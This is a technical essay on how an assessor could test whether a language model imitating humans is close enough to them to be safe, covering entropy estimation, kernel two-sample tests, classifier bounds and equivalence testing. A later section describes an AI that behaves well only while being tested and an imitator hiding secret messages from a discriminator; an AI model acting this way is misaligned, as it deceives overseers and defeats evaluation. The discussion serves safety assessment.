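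The probability floor discussed earlier makes the limit finite but still too large. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ per token, such a reply can add about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats to the divergence, 25 times the tolerance.

Rare events also limit what an assessor can prove against an imitator if its owner releases its replies but not its probabilities. With n samples from each of two distributions, no distribution-free method can reliably certify a KL divergence above log n, according to a version of another theorem by McAllester and Stratos given in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019). For a million samples, this limit is 13.8 nats.

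Suppose an imitator lets a real human write each reply with probability one in a million. Its probability for any reply is then at least a millionth of the human probability, so the forward KL is at most log(10⁶) = 13.8 nats. But there is a 37% chance that a sample of a million replies includes none written by the human. The earlier comparison with a rival model could prove a larger divergence, of nearly 20 nats, because the assessor knew the exact probability that each model gave to every human reply.

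### Assuming that there are few possible replies

An assessor can certify a small divergence if they can assume something that rules out the list, such as that people choose among a known, limited number k of possible replies.

The obvious way to estimate the entropy is to count how often each reply occurs and put the frequencies into the entropy formula. This estimate is too low on average because replies missing from the sample contribute nothing to it. If a million sampled replies are all different, the formula gives log(10⁶) = 13.8 nats whatever the true entropy is. This method needs at least on the order of k samples.

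Repeat counts allow a better estimate because they contain information about what the sample has missed. In the 1940s, the statistician R. A. Fisher used repeat counts of butterflies from a two-year expedition to Malaya to predict that a second expedition would find about 75 new species. Valiant and Valiant's method finds a distribution that would produce repeat counts like those in the sample, then calculates its entropy. For a fixed accuracy, it needs on the order of k/log k samples, and no method can reduce that by more than a constant factor.

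Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, work out how the number of samples depends on the permitted error ε. Apart from a constant factor, it is the larger of

k / (ε log k) and (log k)² / ε²

The first term comes from bias, and the second is ordinary sampling noise. With n samples, one can estimate a quantity without bias only if it is a polynomial in the probabilities of degree at most n. Entropy contains a logarithm, so it isn't a polynomial and has no unbiased estimator. Wu and Yang keep the bias small by replacing the entropy formula for rare outcomes with the polynomial that fits it best.

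This works well for the email example, which has only three options. About ten million decisions about comparable emails would be enough to certify a near-perfect imitator at 10⁻⁶ nats. That is fewer than the entropy formula requires, because the log loss and the entropy are measured on the same decisions and most of the sampling noise cancels.

For written replies, k is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, and even a rough estimate would take around 10⁴⁶⁹⁵ replies. Ignoring the constant factor, a million replies are enough only if k is at most about 17 million. But if people chose among only 17 million replies, their entropy would be at most log(17 million) = 16.6 nats, and an imitator with a log loss of 2,500 nats would have a divergence of at least 2,483 nats. Any k small enough for a million replies to suffice would therefore rule out a small divergence for this imitator.

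### Assuming a short memory

The assessor could instead assume that each token depends only on the few tokens before it. The frequencies of short strings would then determine the entropy of the whole reply, and short strings do recur in a large sample.

If each token depends only on the one before it, there are 50,000² = 2.5 billion probabilities to estimate. If it depends on the previous two, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴, and the test set contains only a billion tokens. Foster and colleagues bound the error of an imitator that learns such a table of probabilities. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared Hellinger distance per reply is at most on the order of the number of table entries divided by the number of training replies. Bringing this bound down to 10⁻⁶ would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ replies, even when each token depends only on the one before it.

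People don't write with such a short memory anyway. If they did, giving a language model more context wouldn't improve its predictions, but Scheibner and colleagues found that log loss on web text was still falling after 10,000 characters of context.

A longer memory would be more realistic, but the assumption would then no longer exclude the list. At 2.5 nats per token, 20 consecutive tokens contain about 50 nats of information. The list has 10¹⁴ entries of 1,000 tokens each, so identifying a position in it takes only about 39 nats. Somebody who remembered only the last 20 tokens could therefore almost always tell where they were in the list and continue the entry. The assumption helps only if people's memory is shorter than about 20 tokens, which is far too short to describe how they write.

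### Assuming that the human is one of the candidate networks

The third assumption is realizability, which the imitator that asks for help also needed. Here it means that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the human probabilities exactly. Let Π be the set of all networks that training could produce, |Π| their number and n the number of training episodes. Foster and colleagues show that if the human is in Π and training finds the network with the lowest log loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

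H² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator and the human over whole episodes. This bound doesn't require a held-out test set or an entropy estimate.

A wrong network at squared distance H² from the human has probability at most (1 − H²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nH²/2), of achieving a log loss on n human episodes at least as low as the correct network's. There are fewer than |Π| wrong networks, so the probability that any network at that distance or further achieves such a low loss is at most |Π|e^(−nH²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for H² gives the bound.

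Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance because log loss has no upper limit. A single reply to which the imitator assigns a tiny probability can make the KL divergence huge, but not the Hellinger distance. The bound therefore doesn't certify the forward KL, but it does cover the safety requirement. If humans never write the harmful reply, the imitator's probability of writing it is at most H², so H² ≤ 10⁻⁶ is enough.

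A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 billion bits, so |Π| is 2 to the power of 16 billion and log |Π| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. The required number of training replies is

n = 2 × 1.1 × 10¹⁰ / 10⁻⁶ = 2.2 × 10¹⁶

Eight billion people writing 100 replies a day would need about 76 years to produce the required 2.2 × 10¹⁶ replies. With a million replies, the bound on H² is about 22,000, although H² cannot exceed 2. Counting every bit may overstate how flexible the network is, but even if 1% of the bits were enough to describe it, training would still take 2.2 × 10¹⁴ replies.

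Realizability excludes the list, because a network of this size couldn't store 10¹⁴ random replies. But there is little reason to think it holds for people, and no sample can confirm that a human population matches some network exactly. It held by design in the experiments by Foster and colleagues, because the expert was itself a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture.

Foster and colleagues also prove a version for less ideal conditions, which replaces the 2 in the bound with a 6 and adds two terms. The first is twice the gap, in nats per episode, between the training loss and the lowest loss any network in Π could achieve. For a total of 10⁻⁶, training would have to come within 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per reply of that minimum, which nobody knows. The second term depends on how far the best network in Π is from the human in chi-squared divergence, which can be infinite even when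 the Hellinger distance is small.

Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when the human isn't in Π, which could be because the network is too small to represent everything people write or because its input includes less of the history than the human remembers. They construct cases where some network in Π is close to the human, but training on log loss produces another whose squared Hellinger distance from the human is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length. For 1,000-token replies, the best network could have a squared distance of 10⁻⁶ and the trained one something like 10⁻³. Any training objective that adds up a loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. One estimator avoids it but is computationally impractical.

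### Is the list too far-fetched?

Nobody thinks that people reply from a secret list of 10¹⁴ entries, and hardly anyone would believe that the entropy of 1,000-token human replies is 33 nats. It is therefore reasonable to object that the theorem concerns a human population that doesn't exist. Such sources do exist among machines, though. If a chatbot gets all its randomness from a 64-bit seed, it can give at most 2⁶⁴ different replies to the same prompt, so their entropy is at most about 44 nats, however varied they look.

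McAllester and Stratos leave open the possibility of estimating large entropies accurately. In one experiment they tried to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. The true value was 106.3 nats, and six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. Estimating the two entropies by the log losses of trained models, and subtracting, gave 104.2. That estimate had no guarantee, but it was close because the models had roughly the right mathematical form for the data. An assessor who replaced the human entropy with the log loss of an excellent rival model might likewise get a good estimate of the divergence, but could not tell from the sample how accurate it was.

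To turn such an estimate into a certificate, the assessor has to state what is known about people and show that this knowledge is precise enough. Common sense is enough to rule out an entropy of 33 nats, but the assessor has to rule out every entropy more than a millionth of a nat below the log loss.

Habits much more ordinary than replying from a list can cause an even larger difference. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is a copy of some older text, that there are 100 million such texts, and that neither the assessor nor the imitator has seen any of them. About 1,000 of the million test replies are then copies, but the chance that any two copy the same text is only 0.5%. If the copied texts also read like other replies, the assessor can't detect the copying from the sample. But the copying lowers the human entropy by about 2.5 nats. The imitator's log loss stays the same, so its divergence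 is about 2.5 nats higher, which is 2.5 million times the tolerance.

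## Looking for differences with kernel tests and trained classifiers

An assessor who can't certify that the divergence is small can still look for evidence that it is large. A rival model with a lower log loss is one source, and two-sample tests are another. These tests need neither a rival model nor the imitator's probabilities. The assessor collects human and imitator episodes, computes a statistic that tends to be larger when the two groups differ, and checks whether it is larger than chance would explain.

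The imitator generates each episode entirely by itself, in the same contexts the humans had. Log loss measures only how well it predicts the next token of human text, so a two-sample test can reveal mistakes that build up when the imitator continues its own text.

A test can report a difference when the two distributions are identical. The assessor sets the probability of this false alarm in advance, usually at 5%. The test can also miss a real difference, and its power is the probability of detecting one. A test with little power will pass almost any imitator, so a pass isn't evidence of similarity. To look for such evidence, statisticians use equivalence tests, some of which are built on the same statistics as the tests for a difference.

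### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two replies are. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares average similarities within and between the groups. If x and x′ are independent human replies, and y and y′ independent imitator replies, then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E means the average. To estimate it from n replies of each kind, the assessor replaces these with sample averages and leaves out comparisons of a reply with itself:

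MMD² ≈ [Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)] / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / n²

The first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j, and the third over all pairs.

The simplest kernel is 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then Σ (p(x) − q(x))². In the email example, this is 0.02 for the erratic person and 0.32 for the predictable one. But with 1,000-token replies, the sample may contain no two identical replies, and the estimate is then exactly zero no matter how bad the imitator is.

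The kernel therefore has to recognise partial similarity. One common approach is to turn each reply into a list of d numbers, for instance with an embedding model (a network that gives similar texts similar numbers), and use the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If it is far too small, all replies look unrelated, and if it is far too large, they all look alike. The usual choice is the median distance between pairs of replies. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that no theory explains when this median heuristic is a good choice.

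With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions of number lists are identical. Even then, the replies themselves may differ. If the embedding model gives a harmful reply the same numbers as a harmless one, no test on those numbers can tell them apart.

The assessor also needs to know how large the estimate could be by chance. The permutation procedure works this out from the sample:

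1. Compute the squared MMD between the human and imitator replies.
2. Pool all the replies, shuffle the labels "human" and "imitator" at random, and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000.
4. Report a difference if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the imitator is perfect, the labels are arbitrary, so the original value is like the value from any other shuffle and lands in the top 5% only 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any distribution, provided the replies are independent. If 10,000 people wrote 100 replies each, their repeated habits can cause a false positive even when the imitator matches the population exactly. Using one reply per person avoids this. If each context has one human reply and one imitator reply, the assessor should swap labels only within these pairs, so that differences between contexts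 can't affect the result.

### Why power falls with dimension

Reddi and colleagues argue that estimating the squared MMD accurately doesn't imply that a test has power. If the true value is 0.0003, someone who always answers "zero" is off by only 0.0003 but never detects a difference. They were objecting to a common belief that kernel tests work well however many dimensions the data have. That belief rested partly on a theorem that limits the error of the estimated squared MMD to the order of 1/√n in any dimension.

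Another reason was the choice of examples. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and Q is a shifted copy. Some earlier experiments shifted every coordinate by 1, and power hardly fell as d grew. But the KL divergence is then d/2 nats, which is 5 nats in 10 dimensions and 500 in 1,000, so the problem gets easier as dimensions are added. Shifting only the first coordinate by 1 keeps the KL at 0.5 nats for every d. Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the KL stays constant as d grows, because KL limits how well any test can do.

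They ran three fair comparisons with MMD: Gaussians with one shifted coordinate, Laplace distributions (which have a sharper peak and heavier tails) with one shifted coordinate, and Gaussians that differ in the variance of one coordinate. In all three, power fell as the dimension grew, at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic gave the most power for the shifted Gaussians, but larger bandwidths gave more power for the Laplace distributions.

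The shifted-Gaussian case is simple enough to calculate. With γ² = d, which is about the size the median heuristic would choose, the squared MMD is

2 (1 + 4/d)^(−d/2) (1 − e^(−1/(d+4)))

As d grows, the middle factor approaches e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the last one shrinks like 1/d. The final column of the table shows how many samples are needed from each distribution for the squared MMD to be three times the standard deviation its estimate would have if P and Q were identical.

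| Dimension | KL, in nats | Squared MMD | Samples needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0027 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.00027 | 270 |

The squared MMD falls by a factor of nearly 100, but the random variation in its estimate falls too, so the required sample grows only about eightfold. Someone who knew that only the first coordinate could differ would compare that coordinate's average in the two samples, and would need 18 samples from each distribution for the same margin, in any dimension. The kernel test needs more because it includes noise from all the other coordinates.

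A few hundred samples are easy to collect, so dimension alone doesn't make the test impractical for a divergence of 0.5 nats. The bigger problem is that the assessor can tolerate only a very small difference. The almost perfect imitator that writes the harmful reply once in a million times has a squared MMD of at most 2 × 10⁻¹² for any kernel with values between 0 and 1. With a million replies from the imitator, a million from humans, and the same kernel noise as in the 1,000-dimensional example, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 12,000 times that maximum.

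### What larger samples and better kernels can detect

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows which differences the test detects as the dimension p and the total sample size N grow. If N grows more slowly than √p, the test detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If N grows more slowly than p^(3/2), it detects mainly differences in means, variances and correlations. Differences in the third and fourth moments, which describe features such as lopsidedness and heavy tails, start to matter when N grows faster than p^(3/2), and differences in still higher moments only when N grows faster than p^(7/2).

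In 1,000 dimensions these thresholds are about 32, 32,000 and 32 billion. The figures are only a rough guide because the theorem describes growth rates, but they suggest that two million replies in total would reveal mainly differences in the first four moments. An imitator could match humans on all four moments and still differ from them in rare combinations of features. The theory also assumes that the data consist of independent components, which may not be true of text embeddings.

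Several newer methods try to focus the test on differences that the data can reveal. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) mentions work on learning the kernel from data and on combining the results of several kernels. To learn a kernel, the assessor can tune it on half the replies and run the permutation test on the other half. Tuning and testing on the same replies might let the kernel pick up accidental differences and raise false alarms. This method can find only differences that appear in the tuning half, so it will usually miss a reply that occurs once in a million times.

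Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, split the squared MMD into a sum of squared differences along separate directions. Each direction is a numerical feature of the data. They keep the leading directions, along which the pooled sample varies most, and drop the rest, which mostly add noise. This assumes independent samples and a clear gap between the eigenvalue, or strength, of the last direction kept and that of the first one dropped. If the kernel's values never exceed 1 and the gap is 0.01, their error bound needs about 4.7 million samples to apply with 95% confidence, though the test may work with far fewer. Dropping the weak directions is risky for a safety assessor because a rare kind of reply contributes little to the overall variation and may lie almost entirely in those directions.

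Ribero and colleagues base their test on f-divergences, a family that includes KL and total variation. They use half the data to estimate the ratio between the two probabilities at each point, and the other half to estimate the divergence from those ratios. They again set the threshold with a permutation procedure. No single divergence worked best in all their experiments, so they also combine several into one test.

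Ribero and colleagues' power guarantee assumes that the probability ratio varies smoothly. In the theorem's best case, the smallest divergence that the test is guaranteed to detect shrinks like N^(−1/6), where N is the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many samples. For many f-divergences, including KL, the theorem also requires the ratio to stay between two positive constants. A reply that the imitator sometimes writes but humans never do violates this condition because its ratio is zero. The researchers say that the condition can be weakened to hold with high probability, but it could then fail to cover a sufficiently rare harmful reply.

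MMD compares only the average positions of two distributions in the space defined by the kernel. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (Santoro, Waghmare and Panaretos, 2026) proves that also comparing how the data vary around those averages perfectly separates any two different continuous distributions. Each distribution is represented by a Gaussian in an infinite-dimensional space, and the two Gaussians essentially don't overlap, however similar the original distributions are. The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, where individual replies have positive probability. It also concerns the true distributions, whereas an assessor has only samples, and no choice of kernel can add information about the humans to a sample.

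### Testing which language model an API serves

The best-developed use of MMD on language models compares one model with another. Many companies sell access to the same public models through an API, an interface that takes customers' prompts and returns text. A company might save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that customers can use to check for such changes.

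Their kernel counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. They tried it on five models, with 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. (Watermarking slightly changes the choice of words so that the company can later recognise its own text.) The test had much less power against one mild form of quantization, which stores each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32. Tests that depended on exact repeats quickly lost power as replies got longer.

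Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had published. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Testing a service on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

The kernel is good at detecting these changes, but it has a serious limitation as a test of imitation. For each prompt, its squared MMD is

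Σ over positions i and tokens v of (P(token i is v) − Q(token i is v))²

so it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, and not on how the tokens fit together. Imagine an imitator that picks the 40th token with the correct human frequencies for 40th tokens but ignores the 39 before it. If it does the same at every position, it writes nonsense and has an MMD of exactly zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel can't separate all distributions. They chose it because it needs few samples to detect the changes that companies are likely to make.

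The method also needs several replies to the same prompt from both the model and humans. The model can supply as many as the assessor wants, but most collections of human writing contain only one reply to each prompt. The assessor would have to recruit people to answer the same prompts or use a kernel that compares replies across prompts.

A later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), had less success with the test, using the same kernel, number of prompts and reply length. For quantized copies of smaller models, the test's power was always below 20% and usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but a company could avoid detection by answering only 20% of requests with the quantized copy. The two studies focus on different models and set thresholds differently, and it isn't clear what caused the disagreement. An assessor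 should therefore measure power on the system at hand, for instance by mixing in replies from an altered imitator and counting how often the test detects them.

Cai and colleagues also warn that the test may wrongly flag a company that hasn't changed the model, because different software for running the same model can produce measurably different text. So a difference that the assessor detects needn't be dangerous; for example, humans may make more typing errors than the imitator.

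### Classifier accuracy as a bound on divergence

Instead of choosing a kernel, the assessor can train a classifier to tell human replies from imitator replies. The assessor should use equal numbers of each, train on half of the data, and measure accuracy on the other half. All replies by the same person or to the same context should go into the same half, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorizing writers or topics.

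Accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation distance. If a classifier has accuracy a on balanced data, its two error probabilities add up to 2 − 2a. Even the best possible rule can't bring that sum below 1 − TV, so

TV ≥ 2a − 1

Any classifier will do, and the assessor doesn't need to understand how it works. Rearranging the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then gives a lower bound on the KL divergence:

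KL ≥ −log(1 − TV²)

At 99% accuracy, the total variation distance is at least 0.98 and the KL divergence is at least −log(0.0396) ≈ 3.2 nats. For accuracies up to about 94%, Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound, KL ≥ 2TV². The table uses whichever bound is higher.

| Accuracy on balanced data | Total variation at least | KL at least, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
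| 80% | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 5.5 |

These bounds hold for KL in both directions, because total variation is symmetric. The bound is tighter if the assessor also knows the classifier's separate error rates on human and imitator replies. For example, if both rates are 1%, the KL is at least 4.5 nats.

The sample size limits both how small and how large a divergence the assessor can prove with a classifier. Suppose the assessor in the example generates a million imitator replies to match the million human ones, and keeps half of the combined set for testing. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the million test replies, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3 in a million, which implies a KL of at least roughly 11 nats. The earlier comparison with a rival model gave a lower bound of nearly 20 nats.

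If accuracy is close to 50%, its standard error is 0.05 percentage points, and the smallest total variation distance the assessor can prove is about 0.0016. This is 1,600 times the largest acceptable probability of the harmful reply. A classifier that flags only the harmful reply could do better, but the assessor would have to know what to look for, and the sample of imitator replies would have to contain that reply.

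An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the total variation distance is zero, because another classifier might do better. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to separate four models from their quantized copies, using 10,000 training replies and 1,000 validation replies from each version. All the accuracies were between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, even though quantization changes the parameters and therefore the probabilities. They also found that comparing log probabilities was far more sensitive than comparing texts, provided the auditor had a trusted copy of the model. An auditor can't compare log probabilities with a human population, because there is no trusted copy of the population that outputs them.

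### Evidence from real models

Classifiers do much better when models differ in style. Cai and colleagues report that in earlier work, the same kind of classifier distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with about 80%. Gao and colleagues found that their kernel test, when comparing characters instead of tokens, had 100% power to detect swaps between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the power was about 75%.

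These comparisons show that at least one of the two models is far from humans, even though no human wrote any of the replies. Accuracy of 98% on balanced data implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.96 between two models. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any human population to the two models must add up to at least 0.96. At least one model is therefore 0.48 or more from the humans on those prompts, which means a KL of at least 0.46 nats, or 460,000 times the assessor's tolerance.

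Detectors of machine-written text compare it directly with human writing. Some are classifiers trained on examples of both, while others use the probabilities that a language model gives to the text, or look for stylistic habits. If such a detector has 99% accuracy on balanced data, the formula gives a divergence of at least 3.2 nats between the writing model and the humans in that test. But developers usually design detectors for chatbots, which post-training has moved away from pure imitation, so an accurate detector of chatbot text doesn't show that a pure predictor would fail the same test. The human and machine text also have to come from the same contexts, because a detector that separates students' essays from a chatbot's answers to customers may only be detecting the difference in subject.

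Like other classifiers, a detector may fail when text is reworded or comes from a new model, even if the text is no closer to human writing. An assessor should therefore train a new classifier on the imitator in question instead of relying on one built for other models.

### Would an indistinguishable imitator be safe?

The forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* argues that an imitator is as safe as the human it imitates if it passes a very strong version of the Turing test. The post assumes that every human has a machine copy whose outputs no detector can distinguish from the original's, even if the detector combines people and machines and uses up to 10³⁰ computing operations. The comparison covers many copies living through about a year under varying conditions.

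The post then imagines replacing the people who run the world with their copies, one at a time. If a replacement noticeably changed what happens in the world, the rest of the world would be a detector able to tell the copy from the person. By assumption no such detector exists, so the replacement changes nothing noticeable. Once everyone has been replaced, machines run the world, and it has the same range of outcomes as the human one.

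The argument is sound for any harm that a detector can recognise. If the imitator writes a recognisable harmful reply with probability δ and humans never do, a detector that labels exactly those replies as machine-written has an accuracy of ½ + δ/2. If no such detector is more than 50.00005% accurate, δ is at most 10⁻⁶, which meets the illustrative requirement. This bound holds even if the total variation distance is large because of differences that no practical detector could find, such as a hidden pattern in the imitator's random choices.

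But the replacement argument needs much more than that. If each replacement can change the probability of an outcome by ε, then N replacements can change it by Nε. Keeping the total change below 10⁻⁶ for eight billion people would require ε to be about 10⁻¹⁶. The detector also has to stay within its computing limit, but if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, eight billion brains perform about 2.5 × 10³² in a year, which is 250 times the limit. The post suggests that a smaller detector around each person would probably work nearly as well, but this is not part of the proof.

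A discriminator can also miss hidden harm. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares training an imitator to fool a discriminator with training it on log loss. Suppose humans always submit photos of cat drawings, and the imitator submits similar photos with secret messages concealed in them. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, the imitator gets a perfect score. Log loss penalises the imitator, because putting most of its probability on pictures with messages leaves little for the ones humans submit. But a discriminator can reveal an obvious failure, such as an unsolved Sudoku puzzle where humans always solve theirs, while log loss provides no absolute standard for recognising one. This is a good reason to use both, although log loss barely changes if only one picture in a million contains a message.

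An earlier proposal, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, would use the discriminator as a safeguard as well as a training signal. Humans are very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so a discriminator that can recognise catastrophic consequences should classify such an action as the machine's, and operators could then block it. The human also tries to act in a way that the machine can imitate, because exact imitation may otherwise be impossible. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano warns that if a system can't fully imitate its target, the outcome depends on how the system approximates that target.

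The main objection in the comments on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* is that a discriminator receives only sampled behaviour. A machine might recognise that it is being tested, act like a human until the test ends, and then pursue other goals. One commenter compares this to a bank that tests job applicants for honesty when the vacancy has attracted skilled con artists, who will all pass. The post's author replies that a machine that later behaves differently has failed the strong test, since the test covers all circumstances. The commenters point out that nobody can complete such a test before its result is needed.

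The author also argues that the simplest model that mimics a human would have no room for exotic behaviour. This argument is about training, and a discriminator's failure to find differences lends it little support. Even if the model is not deceptive, a test on a million random contexts will probably miss bad behaviour that occurs in only one in ten million.

A reply to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposes giving the discriminator access to the imitator's internal states, so that it could detect a harmful plan before the imitator acts on it. This could reveal behaviour that no sample contains, but only if the discriminator can recognise such a plan in the network. The assessor can't compare these internal states with a human's, because only the human's words are available.

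## Showing similarity instead of failing to find a difference

A test for a difference assumes that the imitator and humans are the same until the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes it easier for the imitator to pass. With enough replies, every real imitator fails this test, because no trained network matches people exactly. A safety claim should instead start from the assumption that the imitator differs too much from humans, so that a small sample makes it harder to pass.

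### Equivalence tests in drug trials

Drug researchers have long had this problem. The maker of a generic drug has to show that it works about as well as the original, and a trial of five patients that finds no significant difference doesn't show that. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They assume that the true difference is at least that large, and conclude that the drugs are equivalent only if the data make this assumption implausible.

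*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes the simplest version, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the difference lies above the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it lies below minus the margin. Showing similarity requires rejecting both hypotheses.

Suppose that 30.0% of the million human replies and 30.1% of a million imitator replies contain a question, and that the assessor can accept a difference of up to 0.3 percentage points in either direction. These numbers are also invented. If the replies are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.065 points. The observed difference of 0.1 points is 3.1 standard errors below the upper limit and 6.2 above the lower one. Each test needs only 1.64 for an error rate of 5%, so the assessor can conclude that the difference is within the margin. With 10,000 replies of each kind,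 the standard error would be 0.65 points, and the assessor could not conclude this even if the observed difference were zero.

Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate above 5%. If the true difference is outside the margin, it lies on only one side, so we would wrongly conclude similarity only if the test for that side gave a false positive.

This compares only one number, and an imitator could match humans on the share of questions and on nothing else. To cover every possible event at once, the assessor has to bound the total variation distance. Computer scientists who work on distribution testing study how many samples this takes.

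### Identity, closeness and tolerant testing

In identity testing, the tester knows one distribution completely and has samples from the other. It must accept if the two are equal and reject if their distance is at least ε. In closeness testing, the tester has only samples from both. Some papers call this equivalence testing, although it has no margin like the one in drug trials. Both problems have a tolerant version, in which the tester must accept if the distance is at most ε₁, must reject if it is at least ε₂, and may do either in between.

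The usual definition allows an error probability of one third in each case. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote reduces it. Acceptance is informative because the test limits the chance of wrongly accepting any distribution at distance ε or more, whereas an ordinary two-sample test limits only false alarms.

Identity testing suits an assessor who can compute the imitator's probabilities but can only sample from humans. If the imitator is behind an API that returns only text, closeness testing is the better fit. In both cases the test needs to be tolerant, because a test without tolerance may reject an imitator that is very close to humans but not identical.

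The easiest tester to understand counts collisions. Suppose the imitator gives all n tokens the same probability in some context. The assessor asks m people for the next token and counts the pairs who chose the same one. If people choose uniformly too, each pair matches with probability 1/n. Otherwise the probability is

Σ p(x)² = 1/n + Σ (p(x) − 1/n)² ≥ (1 + 4ε²)/n

where ε is the total variation distance and the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The assessor expects about m²/(2n) matches under uniformity, give or take the square root of that number. For the excess to be three times this random variation, m has to be about 1.06 √n/ε².

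The √n factor comes from the birthday problem. Until the sample reaches roughly that size, the answers tend to be all different tokens, which reveals almost nothing about how evenly people choose. The 1/ε² factor arises because a difference of ε raises the number of matches by a fraction of only 4ε².

Real imitators give tokens very different probabilities. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, handle this by comparing each token's count N with the count mq that the imitator predicts, and adding up

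((N − mq)² − N) / (mq)

Apart from some adjustments for rare tokens, this sum is on average m times the chi-squared divergence, Σ (p − q)²/q. Dividing by a tiny q would make the sum unstable, so a preliminary step rejects the imitator if people too often choose tokens to which it assigns almost no probability. The tester needs on the order of √n/ε² samples, and in the worst case no identity tester can beat that by more than a constant factor.

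For closeness testing, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, count how often each token occurs among the human answers (X) and the imitator's (Y) and compute

Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

If the distributions are equal, the X + Y occurrences of a token divide between the two samples like fair coin flips. The average of (X − Y)² is then X + Y, so the term averages zero. A token with counts of 12 and 8 contributes −0.2, while one with counts of 18 and 2 contributes 11.8. A token that occurs only once contributes nothing, so this test also depends on repeated tokens.

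When m is smaller than n, a distance of ε makes the average of Z at least on the order of m²ε²/n, while its random variation is on the order of √m. The difference becomes detectable once m exceeds about n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). When m is larger than n, the average is only on the order of mε² and the random variation for equal distributions stays near √n, so m has to exceed about √n/ε². The required sample size is the larger of these two thresholds, and Chan and colleagues show that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

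### The price of tolerance

Counting collisions doesn't work for tolerant testing. For example, suppose an imitator chooses uniformly among 50,000 tokens, and we compare it with two hypothetical human populations. The first matches the imitator except that it gives one token an extra 0.5% of the total probability. The second chooses half of the tokens 2% more often than the imitator does and the other half 2% less often.

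| | Total variation distance | Increase in collisions | Chi-squared divergence | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite token | 0.005 | 125% | 1.25 | 0.023 |
| Small preferences everywhere | 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

The first population is closer in total variation but has far more collisions. To accept the first and reject the second, a tester must estimate the distance itself, including the contribution of tokens that appear once or never in the sample. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed that when ε₁ is half of ε₂ and both are constants, this takes on the order of n/log n samples, which is nearly enough for most of the tokens to appear.

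Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what happens between no tolerance and this extreme. Apart from constants, tolerant identity testing takes at least

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂²

and their tester needs the same number without the division by log n. One would expect the cost to depend on the ratio ε₁/ε₂, but the ε₂ in ρ is squared. A strict tester is therefore expensive even if its two thresholds are far apart in relative terms.

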